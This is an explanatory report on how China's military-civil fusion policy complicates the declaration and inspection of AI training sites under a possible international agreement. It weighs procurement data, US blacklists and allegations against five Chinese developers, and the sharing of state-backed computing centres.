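# Military-civil fusion and the declaration and inspection of Chinese AI facilities

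## Background: site declarations, inspections and military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's national policy of sharing technology, people, money and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The policy is relevant to several researchers' proposal for an international agreement to limit or supervise the training of the most capable AI systems. Under such an agreement, each government would submit a declaration, a formal list of the sites and activities covered, and then admit inspectors. No government has signed such an agreement.

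Suppose that China and the United States had signed an agreement banning certain AI training runs, and that an inspector visits a declared computing hall outside a Chinese city. A private company is training a commercial language model on most of the racks, and a university laboratory is running an army-funded project on the rest. The inspector asks to see the whole hall. The host has an honest reason to refuse access to the laboratory's racks, since armies generally don't want foreigners examining their research. A host hiding a banned training run on those racks would give the same reason, and the inspector couldn't distinguish the two cases by looking at the cabinets.

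A hall like this is a mixed-use site, meaning it serves both civilian and military users. Military-civil fusion encourages such sharing and also makes a foreign government slower to believe the host's account of the far racks.

### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Computers adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model, a little at a time, until it predicts its training data well. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

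For example, a developer might carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds), using specialised AI chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This would take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10⁶), or about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the hall would need about 40 megawatts of continuous power.

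The chips also have to exchange results at every step of training, so developers pack them close together and connect them with very fast cables. A big run therefore normally fills a building or a campus. Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, and the cooling plant that removes it is large and hard to hide from a satellite with an infrared camera. The site needs engineers around the clock to replace failed parts and restart the run after a fault. The researchers who choose the data and monitor progress may work in another city.

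Chips are the scarce item in China. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, describes developers there rationing computing power because American export controls have cut them off from the best chips and domestic substitutes lag in performance and volume. This scarcity could encourage or discourage sharing. An owner with idle racks has reason to rent them to any paying customer, including the army, while a developer short of chips will want to keep every rack for itself.

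Nothing on the list of needs is inherently military or civilian. Wasil and colleagues think an outsider could use a data centre's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many operations it had performed, accurately enough to catch large violations. But a meter at the gate measures only the site's total consumption, so it can't separate military work from civilian work. In the illustrative hall, an army project on 1,000 chips would use about 3 per cent of the power, an amount the estimate's error could easily hide. The same chips would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in nine and a half months, as much as the largest runs of 2024.

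### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete, and both tests also apply to computing sites. A declaration is correct if the listed sites are what the state says they are, and complete if it lists every site it should.

Visits to declared sites can test whether a declaration is accurate, but not whether it is complete. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran an undeclared weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency now compares governments' declarations with satellite images, a practice that Wasil and colleagues cite as a model for AI. They similarly divide possible violations into forbidden training runs at known data centres, such as runs above an agreed FLOP limit, and data centres that the agreement does not allow, which their owners have a strong reason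 not to declare.

Even checking that a declaration is correct takes more than a visual inspection. An inspector can count chips and trace cables to work out how large a training run the site could support, but the chips' past activity leaves no visible trace. Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors would need some rule about the hardware itself, such as a requirement that chips log their activity, to detect a prohibited run during a visit.

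A military tenant makes it harder to check that a site's description is accurate and that the list of sites is complete. At a listed site, the host government will want to close off the military's server racks, so the inspector can confirm only part of the description. The tenant may also give the government a reason, or a pretext under its secrecy law, to leave the building off the list.

### The rise of the policy

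Chinese leaders tried to make one industrial base serve both military and civilian needs long before Xi Jinping. Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), traces the idea to 1956, when Mao Zedong urged the defence industry to keep equipment that could switch between military and civilian production. But the government soon put defence before consumption because it feared war. From 1964 it built some 2,000 large and medium factories, with railways and laboratories to serve them, in the mountainous interior, where Soviet or American strikes would have trouble reaching them.

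Deng Xiaoping reversed the priority with a policy of defence conversion, under which arms factories took up civilian production. By the end of the 1990s, civilian goods made up more than 80 per cent of the defence sector's output. The conversion left lasting ties between the military and civilian sectors. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, came to Shenzhen with the army's engineering corps before he set up the company, which later became an important supplier of telecommunications equipment to the PLA. His military background still affects how American officials see the firm.

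Until then, know-how had mostly flowed out of the arms industry. Two developments reversed the flow. The American victory in the 1991 Gulf War convinced PLA leaders that information technology would decide future wars, and by the 2000s China's civilian companies had overtaken its defence industry in technical innovation. In 2005 the State Council, China's cabinet, formally allowed private firms to compete for defence research and manufacturing contracts. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" at a party congress in 2007.

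Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. He announced a phase of "deep integration" to PLA delegates in March 2015, and the policy formally became a national strategy in March 2016, after the Politburo approved a guiding document. In January 2017 the leadership created a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct the policy. English texts call it either the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development or the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission.

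At the commission's first full meeting, in June 2017, Xi named the areas where he saw the most room for integration. They included infrastructure, weapons procurement, talent training and mobilisation for national defence, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China names key areas of military-civilian integration* (2017). At the third meeting, in March 2018, he pressed for lower barriers between commercial companies and the arms industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*. Ministries turned the strategy into plans for their own fields. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the science and technology plan, *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*.

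*National Strategic Integration* (Cheung, 2023) describes how the Chinese government promoted military-civil fusion with policy papers and trade fairs, then censored the term in 2019 after growing alarm abroad. The government replaced it with "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a phrase Xi had first used with the commission in 2017. Cheung searched five major Chinese outlets and found fewer than 20 mentions of the new phrase a year on average up to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates at the National People's Congress.

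It is not entirely clear how much changed besides the name. Cheung writes that the leadership "shelved" fusion, but he also calls its successor bigger and bolder and reports that the same commission designs and supervises it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) treats fusion as one part of the larger concept. The continuity seems more important than the change. A text given in English in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021) combines the old and new terms and calls for an overall plan for the "integrated use of infrastructure, key facilities, and resources". A large computing hall fits that description well, though the passage does not mention one.

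In his March 2023 speech, Xi called for joint innovation on strategic projects and a role for the national laboratories, which were to cover AI among other fields under the five-year plan then in force. He also called for more strategic infrastructure and support for the PLA's 2027 goals. Apart from such speeches, there is little public material on the newer concept. Cheung found no major official policy document on it and expects few, because the authorities concluded that openness about fusion had hurt them. Foreign governments therefore have less information about which facilities the policy covers than they had in 2017.

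### The instruments

Procurement is the most direct instrument of military-civil fusion. In January 2015 the PLA opened a website for its purchasing notices so that companies outside the traditional defence industry could learn what it wanted to buy. According to Kot, electronics suit this channel because the PLA can buy processors and circuits off the shelf without revealing secret specifications to suppliers it does not trust, and because civilian companies often have better access to foreign technology than arms makers do.

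Far more Chinese firms receive public money than army contracts. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised computing, state-backed laboratories and a National Integrated Computing Network, which is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. According to data Kot cites, government venture funds invested a total of $912 billion, with 23 per cent going to AI-related firms. Of the AI firms that received both state and private venture money, 71 per cent received the state money first. State support is therefore a poor test of military ties, since almost any successful Chinese AI company will have had some.

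Besides contracts and subsidies, military-civil fusion also brings soldiers and civilian researchers together. The U.S. Department of Defense names conferences, research funding programmes, industry associations, key state laboratories and industrial parks as the main channels of fusion in AI. Joint laboratories matter most for inspections because army projects and civilian staff may share the same machines there.

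Chinese law can compel companies and citizens to help the state. The National Security Law of 2015 added economic stability to the definition of national security. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they know of it. A company that had helped the intelligence services could not lawfully admit it to an inspector, so a denial would be weak evidence. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state may requisition civilian property, but only after it has ordered mobilisation. No Chinese owner can therefore promise that a civilian hall will stay civilian in a crisis.

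The Communist Party also works from inside companies. Since 2018 the government has required domestically listed firms to set up party cells, and state bodies have bought "golden shares", tiny holdings that carry unusual rights. The internet regulator gained the right to name a director of the main Chinese entity of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, by taking a 1 per cent stake. That director can reportedly veto decisions about content.

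### What the rules prove about one firm

Taken together, these instruments do not show that every Chinese computing site is a military site. Article 7 concerns intelligence work, and a duty to assist when asked is not evidence that anyone has asked. The director at ByteDance oversees content and data for a civilian regulator, which is political control of a company and does not necessarily involve the army. The Department of Defense says only that the channels of fusion give the PLA an "opportunity" to bring private advances in AI into military systems.

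Showing that a particular firm serves the army requires evidence about that firm, such as a contract, a shared laboratory or a PLA unit's account on its machines. Where the general rules let the state compel a company to cooperate and forbid it to say so, finding no contracts is less reassuring than it would be elsewhere.

Kot calls this problem "distinguishability", meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. The usual explanation for low distinguishability is technical, since the same chip serves both uses. Kot adds a second cause, the political economy of the country that owns the chip. The closer the ties between state and business, and between civilian and military industry, the less a foreign observer can conclude from a company calling itself private. Some scholars he cites believe that the party's hold on private firms has been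 more a matter of rhetoric than of changes in how the firms operate. Kot replies that the appearance of party control is enough to make foreign governments suspicious, and he is right in the case of a treaty that depends on trust in a list of declared sites.

### How well the policy works

American officials have often spoken as if Chinese companies could not be separated from the state. Antony Blinken, as Secretary of State, said that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state." The U.S. Department of Defense writes that the PLA uses military-civil fusion to secure "robust, continuous support" from academic and commercial AI researchers. Cheung reads the newer concept as preparation for a possible major war, in which the armed forces could use the country's whole infrastructure without obstacles. On this view, the paperwork between a company and the army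 hardly matters, because the state can get what it wants regardless.

Researchers who study PLA procurement describe slower progress. According to official figures cited by Kot, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016. Sensitive projects require suppliers with security clearance, which most private firms lack. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, traces complaints in the army's own newspaper, which admitted in 2019 that civilian participation was slow and in some regions stalling. In 2025 officials were still simplifying the certificates firms need to bid. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises better "green channels" to speed civilian technology into the forces, which Tang takes as a sign that the ordinary channels are still blocked. Liao and Arostegui (2026), in *Can the 15th Five-Year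 Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, also start from the premise that the procurement system needs repair.

Corruption is part of the problem. Xi has purged the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which manages weapons procurement, and investigators have been looking into the wider defence industry. Private companies also have reason to be reluctant to sell to the PLA. A firm that does so risks being put on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and losing access to American chips. For a developer that trains large models, that loss could cost far more than a small army contract would bring in.

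None of this shows that the policy has failed. According to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026), the Defense Department sees both disruption and progress, and Tang points out that the PLA advanced a long way in the past decade despite its inefficiencies. The 3.5 per cent figure is also ten years old and covers all kinds of military production. The situation looks different for AI. CSET examined PLA contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that the old state suppliers still led, but that newer private vendors played a substantial role. It could not tell whether fusion policy had brought those vendors in.

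The two camps are partly measuring different things. Blinken's remark is about what the state could demand, and the laws support him on that. The procurement scholars count actual transfers, which were few for most of the policy's life and seem to be growing in AI. Tang advises military planners to assume that the adversary is capable, which is a sensible rule for people who prepare for war. But a negotiator who applied it to every computing hall would have to treat them all as military, and no declaration would be enough.

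The share of Chinese firms that supply the PLA, whether 3 or 30 per cent, is little help to an inspector trying to establish what the racks in a particular hall are used for. Few sites can support a frontier training run, and private technology companies own many of the likely candidates. According to RAND, these companies drive most of the growth in Chinese AI.

The United States also draws on private companies for military AI. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* notes that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for bringing AI models into the daily work of the armed forces. Kot warns against a neat contrast between an American free market and Chinese state capitalism, but he says that an American company can take its government to court, while China's security laws leave a private firm very little room to contest a demand.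 This legal difference would do little to help a Chinese inspector denied access to part of an American data centre on national security grounds.

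## Judging how closely a Chinese AI developer is tied to the military

An inspector at a training site needs to know how close the PLA comes to the machines on which a Chinese company trains its models. This is a narrower question than whether the company has "military ties", a phrase that covers everything from a free download to a joint laboratory. A developer can sell to an army for years without any soldier coming near its training machines.

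### A scale of ties

The table ranks five possible ties by that measure, from weakest to strongest. It is meant to help sort evidence, and no government has adopted it.

| Tie | What happens | Where the army's computing takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A PLA unit copies an open-weight model and runs it | On the army's machines |
| Purchase | The PLA pays the developer for a product or service | On the army's machines, or on servers the developer keeps for customers |
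| Shared people | Army and company staff work together, perhaps in a joint laboratory | Possibly on the developer's research machines |
| Directed training | The PLA pays for a training run or decides what the model should learn | Wherever the developer trains that model |
| Shared cluster | Military work runs on the machines the developer uses for training | On the training cluster |

An open-weight model is one whose learned numerical values anyone can download and run on their own machines, so a PLA unit can install it without paying the developer or giving its name. Because the unit obtains the model after training has ended, inspectors who later visited the hall where the developer trained it would find no army data or personnel, and the host would have no honest military reason to keep them out. The army uses the model elsewhere, but it still benefits from the civilian work, which matters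 for any agreement that exempts military programmes.

When the military buys from a developer, the developer knows who its customer is and is paid for the work. It might adapt a chatbot to military vocabulary and deliver it to a base on a set of servers. American developers do similar business. According to Asia Times, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to bring advanced AI into national security work.

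Most military purchases from an AI developer don't involve its training site, but buying a cloud service may. When the army buys one, the company's servers process the army's queries. The developer may keep those servers in a different building from its training cluster, but the same chips can both answer queries and train models. If the developer switches chips between the two, the army is using a shared cluster.

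Military officers who work alongside a company's researchers will probably want accounts on its computers, and once they have run experiments there, the site holds military secrets. Staff who move between the two organisations can also carry training methods into a military programme. The effect on a training site depends on the shared laboratory. A laboratory of forty people with a small computer room on a university campus might not use a cluster in another province.

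If the army directs the training, the run is a military activity. The data and purpose may be secret, and an inspector who found the run would first have to determine whether the agreement covered it. That depends on the run's size as well as its purpose. An army that pays for a small model to pick out ships in radar images has directed its training, but the training might need only a few dozen chips, far below any limit on frontier runs.

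A shared cluster produces the mixed-use hall described earlier, with its closed-off racks.

Shared staff, directed training and a shared cluster bear directly on a training site because each puts the PLA's people, secrets or computing there. A download or purchase shows only that the PLA finds a company's models useful. If an inspector treated that as proof of a military site, the same reasoning would apply to nearly every developer that gives away a good model.

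The strength of a tie is also separate from the strength of the evidence for it. If the PLA asks for a model by name in a document, that is good evidence of a weak tie. An intelligence claim that a company helps the PLA with its operations would, if true, show a much stronger tie, but outsiders usually can't check such claims.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The best public evidence on purchases comes from the PLA's own announcements. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET gathered 2,857 notices, published between January 2023 and December 2024, in which the PLA named the winners of AI-related contracts. They believe it is the largest such collection in any public study. They picked out the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models to extract the bidders and prices, and checked a sample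 by hand.

3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The closer analysis covered the 338 that had won at least two, counting a subsidiary's wins as its parent's if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. These 338 were sorted into three groups: state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

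Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 vendors, or nearly three quarters. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about three each. However, eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and the top winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. State-owned enterprises' contracts were also larger, averaging $747,340, compared with $170,048 for nontraditional vendors.

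Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. It is a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, whose executives still benefit from its ownership. Its contracts included a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-making aid. Other leading vendors were PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV. These are specialist suppliers, and a company can build most of what they sell without a frontier training run.

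The prices support the same conclusion. The 100-day run described earlier, on about 29,000 chips, would use roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. The average contract won by a nontraditional vendor would pay for about three hours of that run. All the contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over the two years, enough for fewer than four such runs, and they also covered robots, virtual-reality equipment and logistics systems.

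The study has gaps that affect this conclusion. Its data exclude classified contracts, so McFaul and colleagues think their figures almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. A secret order for a large model, for example, would not appear. The data also lack a set of notices from the first four months of 2023. A developer that won only one contract would fall outside the 338. The label "nontraditional" depends on what companies report about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues expect many of these vendors to have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

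McFaul and colleagues also point out that firms that complete a public contract can gain access to work the PLA offers by invitation only. A small public contract may therefore lead to bigger ones that outsiders don't see. An award notice is strong evidence of a purchase, but it can't rule out further work for the PLA.

Some awards to research institutions belong higher on the scale. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won five contracts, including one to develop algorithms for audio data and another for telling magnetic anomaly signals apart. In these cases the army decided what the researchers should build, which is close to directed training. But neither task's description suggests a system near the size of a frontier model.

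### What the PLA asks for

Before it awards a contract, the PLA publishes a request describing what it wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They translated the requests with a language model, read a large subset themselves and went back to the Chinese text when analysing those on command and intelligence.

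The PLA units' requests included software to predict political unrest from news and social media, to combine reports from several sensors on one target, and to make and detect faked video. One request seems to have called for several large general-purpose models to work together on video, speech, text and code. The paper found no requests for major weapons systems. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which the paper interprets as a sign of experiments and prototypes.

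Those terms also suggest that PLA units mostly wanted suppliers to adapt existing models. With six months and a modest budget, a supplier can fine-tune a downloaded model by training it a little further on the customer's own material, but it could hardly assemble a frontier computing cluster and complete a training run.

A request is weaker evidence than an award because it shows what a unit wanted, and the unit may never have bought it. Probasco and colleagues leave out classified documents and don't count requests by type, because many were too vague or mixed several techniques. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite particular ones because they are sensitive. Others can therefore check the general picture against similar collections but can't look up a particular request.

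Another CSET brief, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reviews requests to deploy models trained by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, and concludes that the Chinese military is actively adopting commercial language models. CSET is mainly concerned that many of these models were trained on American-designed chips. Deploying a model means using one that has already been trained, so the requests are evidence that military units either bought models from their developers or went to contractors who had downloaded them for free.

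### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began that April, according to the accompanying press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Military ties were a minor part of the report, but one annex covers Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for cyber operations.

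The committees cite PLA notices that name five families of models: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax, and Zhipu's GLM. Several of the notices were for networks with no outside connection. A model on such a network can't rely on its developer's servers, so it must run on hardware inside the network. In those notices, at least, the PLA was not asking to use the developer's cluster.

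PLA units appear to have asked for most of the strong Chinese open-weight model families, as any customer would who wanted a capable model at little cost. The committees were mainly investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, for using Chinese open-weight models, and nobody takes that use to mean that Airbnb directs training in China. The notices are evidence that PLA units downloaded models, or perhaps bought them where the developer did the installation. They do not show that a developer took part, that the army influenced what a model learned, or that a military job ran on a training cluster.

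The committees also report, with "moderate confidence", that people linked to the Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu. American intelligence agencies use that phrase for information that is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks enough corroboration for more certainty. If the visits took place, somebody at Zhipu knew the company was dealing with the military, whereas the military could download a model without the company knowing. But the visitors may have come to see a demonstration, complain about a product or plan joint research, and only joint research would bring the military near the computers used for training.

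Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, wrote the report to argue for action. It makes 12 recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also relied partly on classified briefings and attached a classified annex. They may therefore have better evidence on Zhipu than they could publish, but a foreign government, or an inspectorate with staff from many countries, could not rely on evidence it had never seen.

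### What an American listing establishes

Like the Entity List, the 1260H list often comes up in arguments about Chinese AI companies. It contains the firms that the US Defense Department considers Chinese military companies, and is named after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. Journalists and politicians sometimes cite either list as if it settled whether a company works for the PLA.

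The Pentagon updated the 1260H list on 8 June 2026 and added Alibaba and Baidu. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, counts 17 new parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of companies already on the list. The official text, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), gives the legal basis for each entry, usually in a sentence or two.

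Alibaba is listed on the grounds of an indirect affiliation with SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's shares in state-owned companies, and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates China's technology industry. Under the 1260H law, an affiliation with the ministry is enough to make a company a "military-civil fusion contributor". Baidu is listed on the same two grounds. Neither entry mentions a contract, a laboratory or a computing site. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* describes the argument as holding even without any direct relationship with the armed forces.

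These grounds are broad enough to include NIO, an electric carmaker listed for links to the same commission and ministry. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is listed because it received two Chinese government titles for promising manufacturers, "Little Giant" and "Single Champion", which the Pentagon counts as help from military planners. Some entries are more specific. The notice records that Geosun received a military production licence, and it lists Tencent as indirectly affiliated with the PLA itself, without describing the affiliation.

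O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, writes that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with an American presence. She also reports that the Pentagon posted a version of the list in February 2026 and withdrew it within minutes. That version had dropped two memory-chip makers, and White House officials objected that removing them would make them look harmless and help them compete with American and South Korean companies. Both were back on the list in June. Diplomacy and trade therefore had some influence on which companies were listed.

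The list also omits companies for reasons unrelated to the PLA, because the law covers only firms that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are all absent from the June list, but this doesn't show that they have no military ties. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data, all of which had won PLA contracts, were under no American sanctions. Baidu, by contrast, is on the 1260H list for its ties to civilian bodies.

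The Entity List has a different legal test. The Commerce Department can add an organisation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Those activities need not be military. iFlytek has been on the list since late 2019, and McFaul and colleagues link the listing to its role in police surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that its AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

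Neither test requires an agency to establish who ordered a training run or whose jobs a cluster ran. A listing is an administrative decision about which firms American agencies should buy from or American companies should supply, and a general risk is enough to justify one. The agencies may hold more specific evidence in secret, but a negotiator who relied only on the published grounds would learn almost nothing about what happens at an Alibaba or Baidu training site.

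### Five developers on the scale

PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that the House Select Committee on China claimed in April 2025 that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a "Chinese military company". The committee also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful methods to copy American models. The first allegation suggests a closer tie to the military than it shows, because "Chinese military company" is the legal label for any firm on the 1260H list, which includes state telephone operators such as China Mobile. The second, if true, concerns theft from competitors and has no bearing on ties to the PLA.

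A more serious allegation followed in June, when Reuters reported that a senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. If the official is right, DeepSeek knew whom it was helping, which is a closer tie than the military merely downloading its models. The allegation does not by itself show that the army's work runs on the machines where DeepSeek trains its models.

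In a later letter about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek, Moolenaar described the developer as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems", according to the House Select Committee on China. This fits the requests that CSET found, but it is unclear from the phrase who did the integrating, and a PLA unit or a contractor could have done it with a downloaded copy. The procurement documents are therefore firm evidence of a download, while the State Department official's allegation, if true, would place DeepSeek's tie to the military at the level of a purchase or higher. A denial from the company would be relevant to that allegation but not to the download, since anyone can download its models for free.

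PLA requests also name Alibaba's models, so the evidence that the PLA has downloaded them is as strong as it is for DeepSeek's. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging a closer tie. According to Asia Times, the memo cited declassified "top secret" intelligence and claimed that Alibaba gave technical support to PLA operations against American targets. It alleged that the company handed over customers' data, including payment records and internet addresses, and that employees passed on AI services and knowledge of unpatched software flaws. Alibaba called the accusations a malicious public relations effort to damage relations between China and the United States.

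Alibaba has also gone to court over the 1260H list. *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026) reports its argument that its business is commercial and that the Pentagon labelled it without evidence. In October 2026 a federal judge in California gave Alibaba a partial victory, ordering the government to stop denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with it (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The judge did not rule on the listing itself (The Business Times, *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*), so neither side can yet cite the case as proof.

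If the memo is right, Alibaba knowingly supplies the PLA. The PLA would be at least a customer, though the relationship looks more like direct help to an intelligence service. That would be a grave matter for the United States, but it wouldn't show what Alibaba's training machines are used for. The AI services in the memo might have run on the same chips as training, or on servers far from any training cluster. An inspector would have more reason to look closely at Alibaba than at DeepSeek, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business as well as training its own models. Alibaba's denial doesn't show that the memo is wrong, since Chinese law would forbid the company to admit to intelligence work.

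The main public charge against Baidu is its place on the US military-company list, which rests on affiliations with two civilian government bodies. MLex's *China pushes back as US military-company list expands to Alibaba, Baidu, NIO* (2026) reports that all three companies rejected their listings. Baidu's affiliations are not enough to place it on the scale, because a company can answer to a ministry without the PLA ever having used its products. The PLA may well have used Baidu's, but the listing notice gives an inspector no reason to treat Baidu's data halls differently from those of any other large Chinese developer.

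**Zhipu.** There is good evidence that PLA units wanted Zhipu's GLM models, and the visits by people linked to the Cyberspace Force, if they took place, are a sign of direct contact. The House chairmen write that an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open-weight model able to build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A cyber force has reason to want such a model whether or not it helped make it. For now, the relationship is best classed as a download, with some evidence pointing towards a purchase or shared people. One more good document, such as an agreement to set up a joint laboratory, would change the assessment of Zhipu more than that of the other four developers.

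Little public evidence ties MiniMax to the military beyond the appearance of its models in PLA notices. Those notices are evidence only that the PLA downloaded the models, which MiniMax could not have prevented after releasing them. Anyone arguing that every Chinese developer is an arm of the PLA would therefore have to rely, in MiniMax's case, on the laws that let the state demand help.

None of the published evidence on these five developers shows PLA work being done on a training cluster. This offers limited reassurance, because procurement notices record what the PLA buys and from whom, but seldom need to specify which machines the supplier uses. A developer that let the PLA use part of its cluster could have the same public record as one that only sold it software. Whoever operates the machines holds the records that could distinguish the two cases, such as leases, user accounts and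 logs of past jobs.

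## Finding out who uses China's state-backed computing centres

It can be hard to tell who operates the machines at a state-backed computing centre (one that the Chinese government or a state-owned firm has built, funds or runs), and therefore who holds their records. A city may own the building while a telecom company runs it, and hundreds of customers may share its Huawei chips.

### Owners and users

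Chinese computing sites fall into seven broad types.

| Type of site | Usual owner | Usual users | How military work could arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cluster | A private technology company | The company's researchers | Joint research, or a training run the army pays for |
| Commercial cloud | Alibaba, Huawei and other cloud sellers | Paying customers of every kind | A PLA unit or its contractor rents servers |
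| Telecom operator's centre | China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom, all state-owned | Businesses, hospitals, local governments | A service contract with a military or security body |
| Local government AI computing centre | A city or province, often with a technology firm | Start-ups, universities, local industry | A local arms maker buys time |
| National supercomputing centre | Central and local government | Scientists and engineers | Simulation for weapons and aircraft |
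| State laboratory | Central or local government | Its own staff and partner companies | A joint project |
| Military or defence university | The PLA or a civilian ministry | Staff and students | The university's own research |

These types overlap, and the available counts divide them differently. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 AI computing centres in 2023. Many of the 633 probably held few AI chips, since ordinary web services and storage don't need them.

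A computing centre's ownership is a poor guide to the work done there. China Mobile is state-owned, but its network in Hubei province helps a hospital in Jingzhou read CT scans. A private cloud company with no public link to the army may be renting servers to a university that designs missiles.

### The National Integrated Computing Network

Chinese planners want customers to use computing power without caring whose machines supply it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, launched the National Integrated Computing Network in 2021 to connect computing centres across the country, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The network is part of a wider plan to move computing work to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments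 set up in 2018, leads part of it with Huawei. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, expects people to buy computing power as they buy electricity, without asking where it comes from.

CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) describes a May 2025 plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The plan called for common standards and identifiers by 2026, and for national, regional and industry platforms to link computing resources regardless of who provides them.

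A customer of such a platform submits a job with its deadline, budget and preferred type of chip. Scheduling software compares the request with the free capacity at the connected centres, chooses a centre and sends the program and data there. The centre runs the job and returns the result. If the customer deals only with the platform, the centre might have only an account number for the job.

One job can also run on machines belonging to different owners. Suppose a customer wants to search a million satellite photographs for ships. The software could send a third of them to a telecom operator's data hall, a third to a city's AI centre and a third to a private cloud, because it can search each photograph separately. No owner would hold the whole job or necessarily know whether the customer was a fishing agency or a navy.

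A frontier training run is much harder to split, since its chips must exchange results at every step. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes two obstacles to pooling computing power for any kind of work: many centres in western China exceed the network's 20-millisecond target for delay, and different data halls use different chips and software. For now, a developer would more likely run a large training job entirely on one campus. That campus could still belong to an organisation with no other connection to the developer.

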